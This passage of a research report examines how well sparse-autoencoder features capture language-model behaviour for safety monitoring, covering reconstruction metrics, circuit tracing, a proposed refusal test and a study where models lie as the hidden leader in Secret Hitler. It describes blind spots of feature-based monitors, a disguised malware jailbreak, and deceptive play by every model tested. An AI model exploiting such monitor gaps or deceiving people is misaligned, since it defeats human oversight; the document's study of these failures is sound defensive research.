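Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, and both averages run over every token in the sample. The top line is the squared reconstruction error, and the bottom line is the squared error from always guessing the mean. A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, one that always outputs the mean scores 0%, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0%.

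Averaging over tokens hides rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens. If those tokens vary about as much as others do, the concept accounts for 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.005%, of the total variance. A feature set that missed the concept completely would explain 89.995% of the variance instead of 90%. The 10% that was already unexplained could include 2,000 more concepts of this size.

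The lost concept can still be strong. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, the average direction holds 0.025% of the variance. On the tokens where this concept appears, it contributes 200 times as much along its own direction. It would typically move a linear probe's reading by about 14 standard deviations (the square root of 200), so the probe would hardly ever miss it.

Scoring only the tokens that contain the concept helps a little. The score there would fall from 90% to 85%, which might not alarm anyone. A more direct measure is the share of the probe's signal that survives reconstruction:

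$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{rise in } w \cdot \hat{x}}{\text{rise in } w \cdot x}$$

Each rise is the average reading when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. In the tutoring example, the probe's reading rises by 2.0 for young children and the features contribute 0.1 to that rise, so the share kept is 5%. But this measure again needs labelled examples.

Neither measure detects that a concept is spread over many features, because the share kept is 100% whenever those features together rebuild the concept's direction perfectly. A higher score also doesn't guarantee that the model will perform better with the rebuilt activations. *ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

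### When one direction dominates

Variance explained also gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more, and in many models a single direction has more variance than all the others combined. Early layers produce very large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens, often the first token of a text, and these values can be mostly unrelated to the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models it covers.

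If that direction holds a share $s$ of the variance, the score splits in two:

$$\text{FVU} = s \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - s) \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If that direction holds a share $s$ of the total variance, the FVU understates the error in everything else by a factor of about $1/(1-s)$. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the factor was about 890. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

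The problem varies widely among published feature sets. Leaving out the dominant direction raised the unexplained fraction by only 2 to 5% for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which many researchers use for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It roughly doubled the fraction for Gemma Scope 2 and raised it about a hundredfold for Qwen-Scope. Nearly all of the Qwen-Scope increase came from a few tokens with extreme activations, which the Qwen-Scope team had removed during training. When the researchers dropped roughly the most extreme 0.8% of tokens, Qwen-Scope's unexplained fraction was almost the same with or without the dominant direction.

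Anyone comparing scores needs to know which tokens were used to compute them. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the first token of each text cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share was still 99.7% after the same exclusion.

### Predicting the error

A score reduces the error to one number, but the error on each token is a vector that could contain anything from random noise to concepts the features miss. Engels and colleagues tried to find out what it contains in their study of the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders. They were motivated partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that reconstruction error seemed to level off above zero as the number of features grew.

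They tested 329 published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They skipped the first 200 tokens of every passage, which are easier to rebuild, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted each prediction on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. Because the autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the dominant-direction problem probably matters little here.

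They began with the size of the error, looking for a single direction $a$ such that

$$a \cdot x \approx \lVert e \rVert^2$$

This linear reading of the activation explained 70 to 95% of the variation in error size in most cases, but less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the length of the activation or the number of active features, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

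Missing concepts would explain why this works. Suppose an autoencoder lacks features for two concepts with perpendicular directions $y_1$ and $y_2$, whose strengths are 2 and 3 whenever they are present. When both are present, the error is $2y_1 + 3y_2$ and its squared length is 4 + 9 = 13. Setting $a = 2y_1 + 3y_2$ gives exactly 13 on that token, 4 when only the first concept is present, and 9 when only the second is. The match becomes approximate if the strengths vary or the directions overlap. A match is still only indirect evidence of missing concepts, since other kinds of error might also grow along some direction.

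A harder task is to predict the whole error vector. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ so that

$$B x \approx e$$

and this accounted for between 15 and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. The share was lower for autoencoders with more features or a higher L0.

A concept with no feature leaves its entire contribution in the error every time it appears. A matrix can extract the part of the activation along the concept's direction, so this kind of error is largely predictable. A threshold can also leave error that no linear function can match, because the error grows with the reading and then drops to zero at the threshold. If a feature has a threshold of 3, for example, a reading of 2 goes into the error in full, while a reading of 4 leaves nothing.

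The rebuilt activations were about 10% shorter than the originals, so the matrix might only have been learning to stretch them. If so, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The predictable part of the error is the linear error, and whatever remains after subtracting it is the nonlinear error:

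$$x = \hat{x} + B x + e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error made up a roughly constant share of the variance as the number of features grew, if L0 stayed the same. It shrank when L0 rose. In the other layers the team examined, it seemed to shrink somewhat with more features, but the team had too few autoencoders to be sure.

Engels and colleagues then split the linear error into two parts by extrapolating. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the variance left unexplained by autoencoders of increasing size, all with an L0 of about 60. The curve levelled off above the nonlinear share. They attribute the linear error that would disappear with unlimited features to missing features. The linear error that would remain is the gap between the level where the curve flattens and the nonlinear share.

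In an invented example, an autoencoder leaves 24% of the variance unexplained, and 12 percentage points of that are nonlinear error. If the unexplained variance levels off at 17% as autoencoders get larger, then absent features account for 24 − 17 = 7 points, and the other 17 − 12 = 5 points are linear error that adding features would not remove.

The split relies on a straight-line extrapolation well beyond existing autoencoders, and it assumes that the three parts behave as their names suggest. The team tested this assumption on artificial data. They passed rebuilt activations through the autoencoder again as if they were originals, so they knew every feature in the input. They hid some features to imitate absent ones. They also added noise, either to the activations to imitate material that isn't sparse, or to the autoencoder's output to imitate its own mistakes. Estimates of the two kinds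 of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on something about how learned features are arranged.

The autoencoder's encoder could have caused the nonlinear error. To test this, the team kept the feature directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search that picks feature values for each activation separately. This lowered the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

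### Training new autoencoders on the error

If the linear error consists of missing features, a second autoencoder should find them. Engels and colleagues took a 16,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. Automatic labels for the linear-error autoencoder's features were also about 5 percentage points better at predicting when a feature would fire.

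Both differences point in the expected direction, but they are small. A new autoencoder explained about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, which is a lot for something that supposedly contains few features. It's also unclear how many of the new features matched concepts the model uses. Repeating the test with random feature directions would give a baseline for these percentages. The size of the nonlinear error was much harder to predict from the activation, which is stronger evidence that the distinction is real. Each part of the error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so neither is harmless noise.

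*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained autoencoders on medical questions and answers, again using layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. If general-purpose autoencoders leave linear error because they run out of features, autoencoders limited to one subject should leave less. The medical autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope at any given L0. In the 9B model, where the paper split the error in the same way, a smaller share of it was linear.

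Judging by their labels, Gemma Scope's general-purpose features on medical text included ones for the word "often", "a" and "an", and forms of "get". The specialised autoencoders had features for glandular fever, the hair cells of the inner ear and fractures of the femur. This fits the idea that much linear error comes from missing features.

The measurements by O'Neill and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that a specialised autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features its subject requires. The training set had about 50 million tokens, so a disease mentioned once in every ten million would have appeared about five times, and failing to learn a feature for it would barely change the variance explained.

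### Larger autoencoders fail on the same tokens

More features might be expected to help most where a small autoencoder does badly. Engels and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of autoencoders on the same tokens. They multiplied the smaller one's squared error on each token by a single constant $c$, the same for all tokens, and checked how well this predicted the larger one's:

$$\lVert e_{\text{large}} \rVert^2 \approx c\, \lVert e_{\text{small}} \rVert^2$$

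The predictions were good for every pair of autoencoder sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, though less so when the two sizes were far apart. The larger autoencoders had smaller errors overall, but their errors were mostly large on the same tokens as the smaller ones' errors. When the team split each token's error into a linear and a nonlinear part, the linear part shrank as features were added and the nonlinear part stayed about the same size.

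A developer could train a small feature set first and use this to find the kinds of text that the planned one will handle badly. But the comparison only covers the size of the errors. Two autoencoders can have equally large errors on a token while missing different things, and an error of ordinary size can contain the one concept a safety team needs to monitor.

### Counting concepts

Researchers can take a list of concepts and count how many have a feature, instead of measuring variance. This gives each concept equal weight, whether it appears on one token in a hundred or one in a million.

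In a 2024 check cited by O'Neill and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers confirmed that their model Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, then looked for a feature for each one. In their largest set, of 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To decide whether a concept had a feature, they gave the model a prompt ending in the concept's name, had a language model describe the five strongest features on the last token, and had a person judge whether any description singled out the concept. The description "mid-20th century physicists" would be too broad to count for Richard Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just specific enough.

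The same team found that frequency largely determined which concepts got a feature. They checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A name had a 50% chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once per $N$ words, where $N$ was the number of features that ever fired, only about 12 million of the 34 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion features that fire to have a 50% chance of getting its own.

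A borough without its own feature may still be recoverable from a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Counting the boroughs that have their own feature therefore can't distinguish a concept that is absent from one that is spread across several features.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that Anthropic measured how often a feature's concept is present when the feature fires, but not how often an important concept gets a feature. Its author took 22 safety-related features from Anthropic's set of one million, looked for related ones in the set of 34 million, and counted 7 that recurred. This is weak evidence that the larger set lacks the other 15 concepts, because their features may have split.

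### A count with maps as the answer key

Counting is easier when a trustworthy list of concepts already exists. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies models that turn satellite images into embeddings, lists of numbers that each describe a 10-metre square of land. AlphaEarth, one of these models, uses 64 numbers per square. The list of concepts comes from published land-cover maps, which show whether a square contains forest, cropland, a road and so on.

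They trained autoencoders with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per square, and scored every feature against 159 classes from the maps. A class counted as covered if at least one feature distinguished it from everything else with an AUC above a cut-off, including by being reliably inactive on that class. For comparison, they scored each raw number and each principal component in the same way. They also included a BatchTopK autoencoder with random feature directions and trained only its encoder.

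| AlphaEarth representation | Variance explained | Classes covered, cut-off 0.60 | Classes covered, cut-off 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 100% | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components | 100% | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka | 97.0% | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 140 | 116 |
| Early penalty-based design | 93.4% | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK, random directions | 77.5% | 129 | 110 |

The 64 raw numbers and the principal components each covered more classes than any autoencoder's 1,024 features. The same was true for Tessera, a second satellite model. Variance explained was a poor guide to the number of classes covered. For example, the autoencoder with random directions explained much less variance than the penalty-based one but covered more classes. Each autoencoder was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but this difference is fairly large.

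The raw embedding numbers are not easy to interpret, despite their high count. When Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 broad groups, the typical raw number responded to 12 of them. Most Matryoshka features responded to none, and only 12% responded to more than one. The autoencoder with random directions had nearly the same pattern, so its features were specific because they rarely fired, not because they reflected anything learned about land. Satellite embeddings are much smaller than language-model activations, so there is no reason to expect the same figures in a language model.

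### What the count depends on

The choice of cut-off affects sparse features far more than raw numbers. If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of a class and never outside it, its AUC is

$$\frac{1 + p}{2}$$

because the squares where it stays silent are ties, which count half. To reach 0.65, it has to fire on 30% of the class. The average feature in these autoencoders fires on only 1.6% of all squares.

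Scoring features one at a time penalises sets that split a concept across several features. Benson and colleagues found separate features for woody vegetation in tropical, semi-arid and northern regions. If five features divided forest equally and never fired on anything else, each would have an AUC of 0.60. Forest would count as covered at the lower cut-off and missed at the higher one, even though the sum of the five features would detect it perfectly. In the results, moving to the higher cut-off reduced the number of covered classes by 24 for BatchTopK and by only 4 for the raw numbers.

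The rule for matching features to concepts can also decide the outcome. Some counts credit each feature only with its best class. Under that rule, 64 raw numbers could cover at most 64 of the 159 classes, and the autoencoders would have had an advantage just because they had more features. Benson and colleagues let one feature cover several classes, and the autoencoders' advantage disappeared. Their rule still requires a single feature to cover a class by itself, which suits a monitor that checks features one by one but is too strict for one that combines them.

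The 159 classes come from 14 overlapping maps. Several maps have their own water class, so one good water feature is counted more than once. The list also leaves out classes too rare to score reliably, which matters for a safety monitor because many of the behaviours it has to catch are rare.

A team could adapt the count to a language model by running the same comparison of the probe, the full classifier and the best single feature on every concept in a labelled list. For example, in a list of 200 concepts, linear probes might detect 180, classifiers over all the features 165 of those 180, and the best single features 90 of those 165. The feature set would then be missing about 15 concepts that the activations contain, and another 75 would be spread over several features.

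## Measuring how much of the model's behaviour the features explain

Variance explained and counts of covered concepts describe the activations, but they do not measure how much the model's output depends on what the features miss. A direction with very little variance can determine whether a model refuses a request, and a large part of an activation may have no effect on the next word. To find out which parts affect the output, researchers change the activations while the model runs and record how the output changes.

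### Running the model on rebuilt activations

The simplest experiment replaces the activation $x$ with its rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ at one layer, on every token, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Those layers then receive only what the features captured. Researchers compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without this replacement. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3.0 to about 5%.

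Many papers turn the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. In the LessWrong thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that the percentage of loss recovered gives a badly wrong sense of scale. In an example from the replies, the original model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the rebuilt activations and to 13 with the activation deleted. The loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or about 91%.

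The 91% score sounds good only because the baseline is so weak. Zeroing the activation halfway through a model destroys everything it has computed about the text, and the resulting loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by giving each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. An unrelated and much weaker model with a loss of 3 would also score 91%.

A less extreme reference point is to replace the activation with its average over many texts instead of with zero. If the loss were then 7, the same autoencoder would score 80%. A percentage therefore means little unless the paper also gives the original loss and the reference point. Bushnaq found that papers often omit these or make them hard to find.

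On a narrow task, the percentage of loss recovered can be high even when the rebuilt activations give a worse loss than random guessing. Suppose a model answers a balanced set of yes-or-no questions with a loss of 0.05, and deleting the activation makes it confidently wrong, with a loss of 5. If the rebuilt activations give a loss of 1.0, the loss recovered is 81%, but guessing at random would give a loss of only 0.69.

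### Converting the loss into training compute

Even a rise in loss is hard to interpret, because the same rise is more serious when the starting loss is lower. Bushnaq argues that going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss falls quickly early in training and later improvements take enormous amounts of compute. He therefore prefers to ask how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the damaged model's loss.

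Answering this requires a scaling curve, which relates loss to training compute $C$. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The equivalent compute, as a share of what the original model used, is then

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The table applies this to the model with a loss of 2, assuming $L_\infty = 1.7$ and $\gamma = 0.15$:

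| Loss with rebuilt activations | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 15% |
| 2.3 | 97.3% | 1% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 0.006% |

An autoencoder that recovers 99% of the loss can thus leave a model no better than one trained with a seventh of the compute.

Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for the 16-million-feature autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the GPT-4 figure to illustrate how much inserting an autoencoder degrades a model. Studying how features interact would require inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could degrade performance further.

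Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, agreed in the replies that effective compute is the better scale and that deleting the activation gives misleadingly large percentages. He also wanted to measure how well people can explain when each feature fires. Without a check like this, a method could score perfectly by copying the activation's raw numbers, which would explain nothing. Neel Nanda agreed too, but said a suitable scaling curve is hard to obtain, so he usually reports the plain rise in loss. The percentages depend heavily on the curve. If $L_\infty$ were 1.8 instead of 1.7, the 15% in the table's second row would become 7%. Nanda also thought that autoencoders could be useful despite a large gap, and that researchers should judge them by how much they help with particular tasks.

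An equivalent compute of 10% does not mean that the features capture 10% of the model's concepts. An autoencoder that reconstructed every concept with small errors could score the same as one that reconstructed most concepts perfectly and missed the rest, but someone building a monitor would much prefer the first.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) briefly trains an autoencoder, at the end of its normal training, to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as its activations, which significantly reduces the rise in loss. This helps anyone who wants to run a model on its features, but it is weaker evidence that the features cover more of the model's behaviour, because a rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to the loss on ordinary text.

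Loss can also get worse while variance explained improves. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports this in the middle layers of models of increasing size, with the number of active features fixed. It happens because activations vary more in the larger models. If the squared error doubles from 10 to 20 while the total variance grows from 100 to 400, variance explained rises from 90% to 95%. The log covers a limited set of runs and does not claim a general scaling law, but the arithmetic applies anywhere. The log recommends using the loss, directly or relative to ablation, as the main test for a feature set intended as a safety monitor.

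The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text, so some researchers compare the full set of probabilities before and after, using KL divergence. This detects changes that the loss misses, such as probability shifting from one wrong token to another. But it has a similar problem of scale. A participant in Bushnaq's thread pointed out that destroying 95% of GPT-4's mechanisms might leave its output probabilities looking fairly normal, because the remaining 5% could handle the most common words.

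### Keeping the error as a part of the circuit

Replacing the activations at every layer with reconstructions may damage a model so badly that little of the behaviour is left to study. Researchers who trace a behaviour through several layers therefore usually keep the reconstruction error as a separate, unlabelled component. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach using Pythia-70M. The team trained autoencoders at three places in each layer: on the activation itself, on what the layer's neurons add to it, and on what attention (which moves information between tokens) adds to it. Splitting each activation into features and an error doesn't change the model's output, because together they add up to the original activation. The team then built circuits, meaning sets of components that produce a particular behaviour, from the features and the errors,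 which are called error nodes.

Their main test was grammatical agreement. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". They measured this preference as $m$, the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. They defined a component's effect as the change in $m$ when its value on one prompt is replaced with its value on the other. Doing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which show all at once how $m$ responds to a small change in each component. The circuit consists of the components with large enough estimated effects.

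Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit $C$ produces by itself:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the whole model. To get $m(C)$, researchers set every component outside the circuit to its average value, and to get $m(\varnothing)$, they set all components to their average values. If the whole model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.5, and the model with all components averaged 0.5, the faithfulness is $(2.5 - 0.5)/(3.0 - 0.5)$, or 0.8.

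Completeness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit leaves out. Marks and colleagues compute the same score for everything outside the circuit, so the ideal result is 0. If replacing the circuit's activations with their averages leaves $m$ at 0.75, the rest of the model still produces a tenth of the behaviour.

Circuits of fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance on agreement, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison is biased towards the features, because an error node counts as one component but is an entire vector that may contain many things. The model's performance collapsed when the team removed the error nodes for the activations themselves, while removing the ones for neurons and attention did less harm. Some of the collapse may be general damage, since removing the errors at every layer disrupts much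 more than grammar. Replacing a few of the circuit's components with their average values also ended the behaviour, even with every error left in place. The features were therefore necessary for agreement in this small model but could not produce it without the errors.

Circuits small enough for people to read explain less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the team raised the threshold until only 86 components remained, few enough to label by hand. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, and some of its components were still error nodes. The team also noticed that errors accounted for less of the effect in circuits built with better autoencoders, and suggested using the errors' share of the effect to measure the quality of a feature set.

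Studies treat reconstruction errors differently, so their scores are not always comparable. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the same two measures on judgements of grammatical correctness but excludes these errors from the comparison.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* warns that the value used to replace a component can also change the result dramatically. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* explains one reason. If a component has the same non-zero value on every prompt, setting it to zero may ruin the behaviour, while replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing. For example, if a team studies refusal using only harmful requests, a feature for harmful requests might have nearly the same value on all of them. Replacing it with its average would then barely change it, so it would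 appear unnecessary to the circuit. Adding harmless requests to the set would reveal its importance.

Backup routes cause a different error. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two components, A or B, is active, and both are active on every harmful request. A circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1. But everything outside the circuit also scores 1, because it includes B, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate and distinguishes it from AND gates, where the behaviour needs both components, and ADDER gates, where each contributes a share. Removing components one at a time would miss both A and B, since the model still refuses when only one is removed. The worst case for a feature-based monitor is an OR gate in which A is a feature and B is in the reconstruction error.

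### Replacement and completeness scores

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried replacing part of every layer at once. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder's features are computed from the activation at one layer and used to predict what the neurons in that layer and later ones will add to it. The team substituted these predictions for the neurons' real outputs and called the result a replacement model.

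With 10 million features, the replacement model for an 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the 30-million-feature replacement of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model.

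To study a particular prompt, the team add the errors back as fixed quantities and freeze the model's attention, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. They then draw a graph with arrows from each component to the later ones it affects. The errors have their own nodes, which have only outgoing arrows because nothing in the graph explains the errors.

Two scores describe how much of the graph depends on errors. Both start by scaling the arrows into each component so that their sizes add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be followed back to the words of the prompt without reaching an error. The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the share of each component's input that comes from something other than an error, and averages these shares, giving more weight to components with more influence on the output. (Unlike the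 completeness measure in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a higher score is better.)

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and that the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. The replacement score falls quickly as chains get longer. If each step loses 20% to errors, about half of the influence remains after three steps.

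Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With transcoders that each cover just one layer, completeness was 0.78 and replacement was 0.37. These scores are for one prompt, and other prompts can score much higher or lower.

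A graph also has to be pruned until it is small enough to read, and anything pruned counts as error. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 components had a completeness score of 0.87. With the default pruning, the graph had 55 components and a score of 0.70.

Good scores don't guarantee that a graph explains the model's answer. When the team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature that fires after "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the model had used attention to select the answer and the graph takes attention as given.

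The scores add up the contributions of all the features, so they can also be high when a concept is spread across many of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders were more specialised. A monitor for this behaviour would need many features even if the error nodes contributed nothing.

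Because the scores come from the graph, the team also checked the graph's predictions against the model. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. This is a fairly good match, but removing features often changed the output too little to be useful, so the team frequently had to push them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly.

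In one attempted jailbreak, the prompt asked Haiku for malware that would search a computer for passwords, with the words misspelled and oddly capitalised. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost everything in the graph on the disguised words was error, so the team could not trace what had activated those features. The researchers think the text was too unlike the transcoder's training data. A monitor that looked for refusal might have worked on this prompt, but one that looked for malware in the request would probably have had little to detect.

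In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, and it concerns understanding mechanisms, which is harder than detecting a concept. Cui, Shen and Yang also found, in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026), that a behaviour can persist through the reconstruction error while developers hold the features associated with it fixed.

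### A test for one behaviour

Averaging the loss over general text hides rare behaviours, just as averaging variance explained does. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse on one token in 10,000, and an autoencoder fails completely to preserve that decision, raising the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss rises by 0.0003. In the earlier example with a loss of 2, this would lower the loss recovered by 0.003 percentage points and leave the equivalent compute above 99%. If the sample consists of web pages, it may contain no refusals. An autoencoder could also score poorly because it handles names and numbers badly, yet preserve refusal perfectly.

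Participants in Bushnaq's thread suggested comparing a model's exam results by subject with and without the autoencoder. Bushnaq recommended talking to the damaged model to learn how it is worse. Either method would reveal more than a single loss figure. A developer who already knows which behaviour matters can test that behaviour directly.

For refusal, a team could collect several hundred pairs of requests that differ in a word or two and have the same number of tokens, such as "How do I steal a bicycle?" and "How do I clean a bicycle?". The model should refuse one request in each pair and answer the other. The team would split each activation $x$ into its rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ and the error $e$. It would then train separate linear probes on $x$, $\hat{x}$ and $e$ to predict refusal, and test them on held-out pairs.

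If the probe on $\hat{x}$ does as well as the one on $x$, the features together contain the signal. If it does much worse and the probe on $e$ does well, the autoencoder has left out important information. The probes on $\hat{x}$ and $e$ can both succeed, since $\hat{x}$ and $e$ may contain the same information. To see how the signal divides between them, the team can apply the probe trained on $x$ to $\hat{x}$ and calculate how much of its original reading remains.

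Next, the team tests what the model uses, by combining the rebuilt version from one request in a pair with the error from the other. They do this at every token of one layer and count how often the model refuses. With invented results, the four combinations might be:

| Rebuilt version from | Error from | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | Refused request | 95% |
| Refused request | Answered request | 80% |
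| Answered request | Refused request | 20% |
| Answered request | Answered request | 5% |

The top and bottom rows show the model's normal behaviour on the two kinds of request, so they also serve as a check that the code works. Under the faithfulness formula, the features alone preserve (80 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 83%, of the difference in refusals, and the error alone preserves 17%.

The two shares need not add up to 100%. If both are close to 100%, either part is enough to cause a refusal, and a monitor that reads features could miss refusals caused by the error alone. If both are close to zero, refusal requires the two parts together. A low share for the features could also mean that the mixed activation is unnatural enough to disrupt the model. To check, the team can swap the errors between two refused requests of the same length. The model should still refuse, and if it often doesn't, the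 mixing itself is disrupting it.

A monitor usually reads only some of the features, so the team should repeat the test for that group, $G$. Starting from the refused request, they change only the monitored features to their values on the answered one:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in G} \left(f_i^{\text{answered}} - f_i^{\text{refused}}\right) d_i$$

This edit leaves the error and all the other features untouched. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend such edits because replacing $x$ with an edited $\hat{x}$ would also delete the error, mixing the effects of the two changes. If the model still refuses, the monitored features aren't the only route to refusal. They may still be one route, so the team should also try the reverse edit, putting the monitored features from the refused request into the answered one. Even a successful edit should be interpreted with some caution, because Lamsiyah and colleagues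 describe a case from earlier research in which changing an activation altered the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Most of the steps come from published work. Smith and colleagues compared probes for harmful intent on original and rebuilt activations, Bricken and colleagues gave a classifier information from the error, and Marks and colleagues measured behaviour after replacing features and errors. This report proposes combining these steps into one test that exchanges features and errors between paired prompts, but no trial of the combined test has been published.

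The probes and the exchanges can give different results. Suppose the probe on $\hat{x}$ has an AUC of 0.98 but the features preserve only 20% of refusals. The probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies refusal, such as a mention of crime. A monitor that relied on it would be more likely to fail on new kinds of request, so the team would learn more by repeating the test on those than by adding more pairs like the original ones.

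They should also repeat it with different random splits of the data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that scores for the same autoencoder can vary more between runs than researchers had assumed. It advises against using two standard tests at their usual settings, including one that removes features and measures how probes respond. The margin of error also depends on the number of pairs. For a refusal rate of 80%, it is about 5 percentage points with 300 pairs and about 11 with 50, which is too wide to tell a feature set that preserves most refusals from one that preserves nearly all of them.

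## Tests on lying and other unsafe behaviour

Refusal is easy to test because anyone can recognise it by reading the reply. Lying is harder because whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model internally represents as true, so a detector has to pick up some trace of that representation. It also has to distinguish lying from text about lying. A feature labelled "deception" may well fire on news stories about fraud but stay at zero while the model deceives a user.

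### The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked named deception features while models were plainly lying. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden minority of fascists wins if the other players elect its leader. Each model received a transcript of five rounds and most of a sixth. In the transcript, the model was the Fascist Leader and had just won a nomination for president, and two players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules banned lying in speeches but included a note that nobody would enforce the ban, and the prompt included an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win".

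All 38 models lied at least once. This is weak evidence of how often each one lies, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies a tenth of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Grok 3 had the lowest rate in the paper, with 2 lies in 10 trials. Removing the politics made little difference, since all six models tested on a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once.

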